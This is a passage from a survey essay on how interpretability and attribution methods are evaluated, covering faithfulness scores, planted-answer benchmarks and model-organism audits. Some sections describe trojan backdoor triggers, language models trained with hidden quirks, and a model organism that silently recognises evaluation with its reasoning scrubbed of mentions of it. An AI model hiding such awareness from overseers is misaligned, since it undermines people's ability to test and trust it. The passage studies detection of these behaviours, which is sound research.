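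Madsen and colleagues favour a different kind of training, in which the model being explained learns from the start to handle partial inputs. They cite work that did this with RoBERTa and GPT-2 without changing either network's design. Deletion then no longer produces unfamiliar inputs, and the test applies to the model in use. This avoids ROAR's main problem, but it doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. It also leaves the conflict between "superb" and "funny" unresolved, because missing words never caused that model problems.

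Madsen and colleagues also suggest searching for the explanation that maximises the score, as Zhou and Shah did, though a high score would then prove little by itself.

### How far do the scores agree?

If the scores all measured faithfulness well, they should favour roughly the same methods. Tomsett and colleagues checked this in 2019 by reversing the order of deletion, so that the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first. With a good map, the output should then stay high for as long as possible. An edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best in this order. Gradient times input came last, although it had done best in the original order with one of the two ways of replacing deleted pixels. The edge detector ranks large plain areas lowest, and painting over a plain area with the average colour usually removes little information.

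Part of the reversal came from negative scores, which gradient times input and SHAP give to pixels they treat as evidence against the network's answer. This test deletes those pixels first. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing contrary evidence could hardly raise its confidence on those. Both methods did worse than random deletion overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 80% or less.

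The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured their consistency with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 if a score ranks the methods identically on every image and about 0 if the rankings are random. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. Some of the variation could reflect real differences, since one method may explain frogs well and another ships. Even so, a method's average score is little help in deciding whether to trust its map of a new image. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied one network and showed only that such scores *can* be unreliable. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) later applied reliability checks to a longer list of scores.

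Saifullah and colleagues found much more agreement in 2026. They calculated how similarly the scores ranked explanation methods across their eight datasets and four models:

| Score | What it measures | Agreement with other faithfulness scores |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Fall in output as the test removes the most important features first | Strong |
| ABPC | Gap between removing the least and the most important features first | Strong |
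| Sufficiency (a version that adds features back step by step) | Output as the most important features return first | Strong |
| Faithfulness estimation | Correlation between attributions and the effects of single removals | Strong |
| Faithfulness correlation | The same for random groups of features | Strong |
| Sensitivity-N | Squared error in predicting the effect of removing random groups | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
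| Monotonicity correlation | Rank correlation between the sizes of attributions and of output changes | Weak, and only with faithfulness estimation |
| Infidelity with random noise | Squared error in predicting the effect of a noisy replacement | None |
| Monotonicity | Whether the output rises at every step as features return | None |

They suggest that agreement among the first six can strengthen confidence in the results, but it does so only a little because these scores overlap heavily. Restoring only an input's ten most important features is the same as removing all the others, so the sufficiency score uses the curve for removing the least important features first, read in reverse. AOPC uses the curve for removing the most important features first, and ABPC is the difference between the two curves. Three of the five strongly agreeing scores therefore come from two curves, and all five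 use the same replacement values. Campbell and Fiske would probably have called much of this agreement reliability rather than validity.

High scores did not settle what the models were doing either. Occlusion, raw attention and integrated gradients did best across all the criteria, which also included simplicity and stability. But they gave conflicting results on whether LayoutLMv3 relied mainly on text or on the image when it classified documents in RVL-CDIP, a large collection of scanned pages. Parts of the image made up 83% of the most important features according to attention, 59% according to occlusion and 18% according to integrated gradients.

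### Is faithfulness incompletely specified?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that we should expect faithfulness scores to disagree, because the general requirement of faithfulness leaves several choices open. Everyone can accept that a faithful explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour, but we can't judge an explanation's accuracy without knowing exactly what it claims. A highlighted word could mean that the answer depends on the word, or that the word is enough for the answer. A list of attribution scores could be a prediction of how much the output will change, or only a ranking.

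They reconstruct eight existing tests and show that each one fixes three things: which inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response, and how to combine the assessments into one number. Four of the tests look like this:

| Test | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The output should fall | None needed, as there is one comparison |
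| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The output should stay high | None needed |
| Infidelity | Inputs with random changes | The fall should equal the predicted fall | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random groups of features replaced | The fall should track the sum of the attributions | Correlation |

On this view, researchers should work out what people will take an explanation to claim, then choose a test that suits that claim. It is a mistake to ask whether comprehensiveness or sufficiency is the true measure of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg had also called the requirement that explanations be faithful incomplete, and proposed adding to it what people understand an explanation to claim.

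Shanklin and colleagues examine a case from American credit law, which requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with a version of Shapley values. The method compares the applicant with a reference profile of someone the bank would approve, and divides the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history.

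The choice of reference profile depends partly on the purpose of the notice. The notice should explain why the applicant failed to qualify, so the profile should be close to the line between approval and rejection. The bank's researchers allow for this, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of each factor.

How to treat factors that act together is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries and omits the other two factors, at 2 each. Yet if credit use had been wrongly recorded as high, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor, and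 the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, changing only one has no effect, so both score zero, as with "superb" and "brilliant". Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that covers both cases. They conclude that anyone who uses Shapley values here has to explain why dividing up joint effects should decide what the applicant hears.

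A test that fits the purpose also doesn't guarantee that the explanation will serve that purpose. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues studied why attribution methods helped people less in more complex situations, and concluded that making the methods more faithful was not a promising remedy.

### Different questions or bad measurements?

Shanklin and colleagues quote a harsher conclusion from a 2025 study by Miquel Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, that some faithfulness scores "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". On this view, the scores disagree because some of them measure faithfulness poorly, and choosing the right one for each purpose won't fix that.

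Both views are right about some of the evidence. The conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness can't be measurement error, because it appears in a model whose every output we can calculate by hand. Monotonicity, however, was a bad measurement in the document study, whatever the question. It is 1 if the output rises at every step and 0 otherwise. Slight noise over many steps made nearly every score 0, so the scores couldn't help anyone choose between explanations.

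Infidelity falls between these cases. Saifullah and colleagues call it unreliable because it gave nearly all the methods the same score. But they tested only the version with random noise. Sensitivity-N uses the same formula with a different change to the input, and it agreed moderately with the other scores. So the formula may be sound and the noise a poor choice for these models. Shanklin and colleagues concede that the choice of replacement value can also belong on either side. The reference profile in a credit notice is part of what the explanation claims, but greying out pixels in a photograph is only a way to remove information, and it can be a bad one.

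Shanklin and colleagues may also make the tests look more alike than they are. They include only tests that judge a fixed model by its outputs, which helps explain why all eight share a standard of accuracy based on outputs. They acknowledge that someone could instead define faithfulness by the model's internal computation, which many interpretability researchers want to understand.

The difference matters even in the film review example. One model could always check for both "superb" and "brilliant", while another checked for "brilliant" only if "superb" was missing. Their outputs would be identical for every input, so infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would give any explanation the same scores for both models. Yet only the second model would have ignored "brilliant" in this review. To tell the models apart, a researcher would have to intervene on their internal activations,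 and would again have to choose what to replace and with what. The circuit benchmarks showed that those choices can also favour methods that share them.

Causal tests avoid the most obvious circularity. A failed test is most informative when it tests what the explanation claims and uses an altered input that the model can handle. A passed test is more convincing when the method was not built on the same operation as the test. But to find out whether a score is a valid measurement, researchers need explanations they already know to be correct. Tomsett and colleagues tried to obtain some by generating images from simple rules, but this worked only for very simple models, and the results didn't carry over to more complex ones.

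## Can models with known answers break the circle?

Models with known answers can break the circle because researchers can score a method against something they built themselves. But researchers usually know only part of the answer. They may know the rule a network follows but not how its layers carry it out. A method that works on a purpose-built model may also fail on an ordinary one.

| What researchers plant | What they know for certain | What they only intend or assume |
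|---|---|---|
| A predictor with a simple formula | Every step of the calculation | That an attribution should report the quantity they derive from the formula |
| Images made of removable parts | Which parts each image contains, and which are enough to classify it | That a network weighs the parts separately |
| A trojan trigger, such as a small patch that makes a network answer "horse" | That adding the patch changes the answer | Which features of the patch the network detects |
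| A transformer compiled from a program | The whole algorithm and where each step happens | That methods work on it as they do on trained networks |
| A transformer trained to follow a program | How it responds to the interventions in its training | That nothing outside the planned circuit contributes |
| A language model trained to have a hidden property | How often it shows the behaviour | That a particular internal state produces the behaviour |

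### When the formula gives the answer

The firmest answers come from models whose formula is a sum of separate terms. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested five attribution methods on such models. For example, if $F = 2x_1 + x_2x_3$ with $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$ and $x_3 = 5$, the first term contributes 6 and the second contributes 10. Attribution methods score single features, not products, so Carmichael and Scheirer add a method's scores for $x_2$ and $x_3$ and compare the sum with 10.

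On 2,000 randomly generated formulas, every method got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. SHAP did best. On additive models trained on four real datasets, its average cosine distance from the correct contributions never exceeded 0.049, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949.

However, the definition of a correct answer favors SHAP. If the features in a group interact only with one another, their exact Shapley values add up to the group's contribution minus that contribution's average over the data. Carmichael and Scheirer added this average back before scoring, so exact Shapley values would always match the correct answer, and SHAP's errors mostly come from approximating those values. For LIME, they multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value. If a term is $x^2$ and $x = 3$, the contribution is 9, but the slope is 6, and multiplying it by 3 gives 18. LIME would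 be marked wrong even if its linear model fitted perfectly near the input. The result is a good reason not to read LIME's scores as contributions, but it doesn't show that LIME gets the slope wrong.

Other tests treat a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation of every prediction. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that this can hide differences between models that make similar predictions. Suppose one model has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 and another has 0.5 and 0.3. Several common scores compare only the order and signs of the features, so any explanation gets the same score for both models, even though the first feature matters relatively more in the first model. These scores also favor methods that give the same explanation for every input.

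### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth drew 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They avoided the problem of unfamiliar images by including birds with missing parts in the 50,000 images used to train the networks, so the networks had already seen birds without, for example, a beak.

The drawings determine which sets of parts are enough to identify a species. A network that classifies nearly every bird correctly must rely on at least one such set, so an explanation that leaves out part of every sufficient set is incomplete. The drawings don't determine how much weight a network gives each part, so Hesse and colleagues estimated this by removing one part at a time and measuring how far the score for the correct species fell. This is occlusion applied to whole parts, and it has the same problem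 with features that can replace each other. The parts allow 2,592 combinations and only 50 are used, so a species has about an 86% chance of still being unique without its tail, the part with the most variants. A network could therefore use the tail even if removing it barely lowers the score. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their "ground truth" assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately.

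Hesse and colleagues scored 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The methods tended to find the important areas, but all were weak at showing how important each part was. The methods also ranked differently from one network to another. The methods may be inaccurate, or a single importance score per part may be too simple a description of these networks, which Hesse and colleagues also consider possible.

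Trojan triggers make it clearer what causes a network's answer. Researchers train a network to answer "horse" whenever a small patch appears, then add and remove the patch to confirm that it controls the answer. The patch plays the same role as the watermark in the earlier example, but the researchers put it there themselves. Scoring a heat map is still awkward. Suppose the patch covers 1% of the image and the score is the map's average difference from a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. A blank map is off by only 0.01, while a map that gives the patch 1 and everything else 0.02 is off by about 0.02, so the blank map scores better. The network may also recognise the patch by one corner, and then the most faithful map would highlight only that corner.

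### Programs inside transformers

Tracr, a tool from 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. We therefore know for certain which algorithm the network runs, but the network is unusual. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of its weights and activations are zero, and that it never packs several features into the same space. They therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 of them from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

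They started from an existing technique called interchange intervention training. It runs the program and the network on one input, replaces an intermediate value in each with its value from another input, and penalises the network if the two outputs differ. This can succeed without installing the intended circuit. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$, and the network adds up three components:

$$A = 3x + 2, \qquad B = x, \qquad C = -x$$

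Only $A$ is supposed to affect the output. The output is always correct, and replacing $A$ with its value for another input $s$ gives $3s + 2$, as in the program. But $B$ and $C$ also affect the output, and their effects cancel only when both process the same input. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output when a component outside the circuit is replaced in the same way. Replacing $B$ alone changes the output by $s - x$, so this stricter training rules the network out. In their 16 main models, components outside the circuit often had large effects after ordinary interchange training but little effect after the stricter version.

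Even then, the guarantee covers only the kind of intervention used in training. For example, a component outside the circuit may add the same constant for every input. Swapping its value between inputs has no effect, but setting it to zero removes the constant and can change the answer. Gupta and colleagues found effects outside the circuits when they set components to zero. They concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

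They then used the models to compare five ways of finding circuits. ACDC beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts of a model to keep. When one score from each method was picked at random, ACDC's was higher about 74% of the time, whereas earlier tests on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the methods. Edge attribution patching did poorly. The version with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, though 16 models are too few to show that the two are equally good.

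These models may favour ACDC, because its patching resembles the interventions used to train them. Gupta and colleagues also noticed that the training had left very small gradients, which could explain why two of the gradient methods did badly. A gradient method could therefore fail on these models and still work on an ordinary network. This weakens Gupta and colleagues' main reply to the complaint that the networks are tiny and perform one task each. They call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, on the grounds that a method that fails on such simple networks won't be faithful on a large language model.

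### A hidden property in a language model

A model organism is a language model deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test whether interpretability methods can detect when a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so.

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most mentions of evaluation from the model's reasoning. The interpretability methods had to predict whether an answer would contain the sign, using activations from before it appeared. They built all the methods on the original model, so none had learned what the sign meant.

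Besides linear probes, they tried the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it tends to make the model produce, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each, where guessing would give 0.5:

| Prompts | Best of 10 probes | Best of 22 Jacobian lens readouts | Best of 18 oracle readouts |
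|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (evaluation cues) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (evaluation cues) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No method was reliable, and these figures overstate performance because the researchers picked the best versions by their results on the same prompts. On BBH, the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so a method could do well there by detecting the format. The oracle's training added little, since the best readout from the original model without that training had a median of 0.58.

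The researchers know exactly when the sign appears, but they are less certain what it means. When the system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation, the sign rose from 5% of answers to 94% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so it does track evaluation to some extent. On one set of agent tasks, however, the same statement produced the sign in only 0.4% of answers. If the model did recognise those tasks as tests, a method that correctly detected this would be marked wrong. The low scores therefore show that the methods predict the sign poorly, but they are weaker evidence that the methods miss the awareness itself.

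### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Planting a behaviour may leave traces that a natural behaviour lacks. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

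Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in these models. The average was 16.3% in students that had learned the quirk from another model's answers, although the students showed it about as often as their teachers. Szablewski and colleagues also tried a more realistic set-up, working the quirk into the preference data from the original model's own training, and the oracles' success rate was 10.8%. The same method can therefore look several times better or worse depending on the benchmark's training recipe. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in 56 models with hidden behaviours. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations.

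Natural behaviours may be harder still. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in models without planted quirks and found its causes by experiment. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread what a short function returns in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. Once they knew such results, the researchers asked another model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the conversation, and others could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAEs.

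None of the three tools improved predictions for either of the two models studied, although all three had helped people or AI agents find planted quirks. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after an AI agent had spent a night optimising the prompts and settings. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because a planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt, such as a secret word, and an auditor can simply flag it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so the auditor is missing the link between cause and behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

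But planting a behaviour doesn't always make it easier to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of the cake, food and submarine models with the logit lens, which converts activations directly into words. The lens produced more quirk-related words for models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Some forms of narrow training had damaged the models, which may have hidden their quirks, but the correlation alone doesn't establish this because the models also differed in their quirks and training recipes.

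To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues average the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

A smaller $q$ preserves more of the original model's abilities but weakens the planted behaviour. This makes the model more normal, but does not necessarily make the planted behaviour more normal. Reducing $q$ shrinks the change from the original weights, $q\,(W_{\text{trained}} - W_{\text{original}})$, but keeps its direction, so any unnatural trace in that direction may become fainter without disappearing.

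Researchers can also tune a method to its test bed, deliberately or not. Flagging concepts that are missing from the prompt works well for secret words but poorly for Gemma's coding mistake. ACDC's perfect results on two compiled transformers depended on replacing activations with zeros. Researchers usually address this by holding back some models for a final test, but models that all come from one recipe share its artefacts. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing on several recipes and base models, including students, with the strength of the behaviour held equal. A method that still works on recipes its developers never used is less likely to depend on a quirk of the training. It may still fail on natural behaviours, so tests like Karvonen and colleagues' are a useful complement.

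### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested so many spots that some passed by chance, and the standard analysis didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations in random networks.

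Their simplest remedy turns the random network into a formal statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network, where it scores $T_{\text{obs}}$, and to $B$ randomised copies, where it scores $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 copies, a score that beats them all has a p-value of $1/21 \approx 0.048$, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy does as well, the p-value rises to 0.095.

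Méloux and colleagues compared probes on a trained BERT model with probes on 20 randomised copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not significantly outperform probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for part of speech did so only in the middle layers. As in the SAE experiments, a random network still carries information about which words are present. The probing experiment is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment, though it doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment.

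Méloux and colleagues call this test "a very low bar", since passing it shows only that training made a difference. Their larger proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate, with a margin of uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives. Researchers first choose which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. For a model $C$ and an explanation $e$, the expected error is

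$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(q(C),\, S_e(q)\big)\big],$$

where $q(C)$ is the model's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference. If several incompatible explanations have the same lowest error, the data cannot decide between them. Statisticians then say that the explanation is not identifiable.

In the film review with "superb" and "brilliant", deleting either word alone doesn't change the model's output. This could mean that the model uses neither word, or that it needs only one of them. More single deletions would not separate these explanations, but deleting both words together would. A researcher who reported only one explanation would be claiming more than the single deletions showed.

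The proposal makes assumptions visible but doesn't remove them. The margin of uncertainty covers only the kinds of explanation the researcher allowed. If every candidate is a single direction, as in the sentiment study, more data cannot reveal that the concept isn't a single direction. Méloux and colleagues accept that the choice of questions and candidates depends on the purpose, and say that which explanation is best is an objective matter only after someone has made that choice.

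A random network is also a weak baseline. Planted models make a harder test possible. Researchers could train two transformers to follow different programs with identical outputs, then check whether an interpretability method can tell which transformer follows which program.

### Judging a method by its usefulness

Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps with a task, rather than whether it is true. *Pando* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language models learn a hidden decision rule about ten named fields, for example whether to buy a car with certain attributes. An AI agent sees ten inputs with the model's answers and predicts the model's answers to new inputs. Other agents also receive an interpretability tool's output for the same ten inputs, so the benchmark measures what the tool adds. It scores predictions against the model's real answers, so the score is valid even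 if the model learned the rule imperfectly. Any claim about which fields the model uses still depends on the model having learned the rule.

The baseline matters because simple approaches can work well. The most effective tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested used other language models to write varied prompts for the model being investigated. Karvonen and colleagues also reviewed four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, including the Claude model that answered English questions in Russian. They found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Someone would still have had to pick the right guess and confirm it, but this result weakens the cases as evidence that researchers needed to read the activations.

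Beating a good baseline shows that a tool supplies useful information, but that information may come from something correlated with the mechanism rather than the mechanism itself. Rawal and colleagues, for example, judge an explanation by whether its top-ranked features allow a simple nearest-neighbour model to predict the original model's output. Their test caught every deliberately misleading explanation in their experiments. But, as with ROAR, an explanation would score just as well if it picked a word that always accompanies the one the model uses. Carmichael and Scheirer compared predictive accuracy with faithfulness directly. Across methods, the rank correlation between the two was nearly perfect for some combinations of dataset and model but only 0.2 for another, though each figure rests on at most five methods.

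A tool's failure at a task is also ambiguous, because the tool may read the activations correctly but only repeat what the conversation already shows. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the tools could only read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Some of those results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows what a perfect tool would score.

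Karvonen and colleagues concede that their task has no practical value in itself, since anyone with access to the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. They defend it as a stand-in for questions that editing the prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested influenced its answer. The value of a practical success also depends on what the user can check afterwards. An engineer can check a hint about faulty training data against the data, but an auditor has no record of what a model suspected, so the accuracy of the tool's account matters much more for the auditor.
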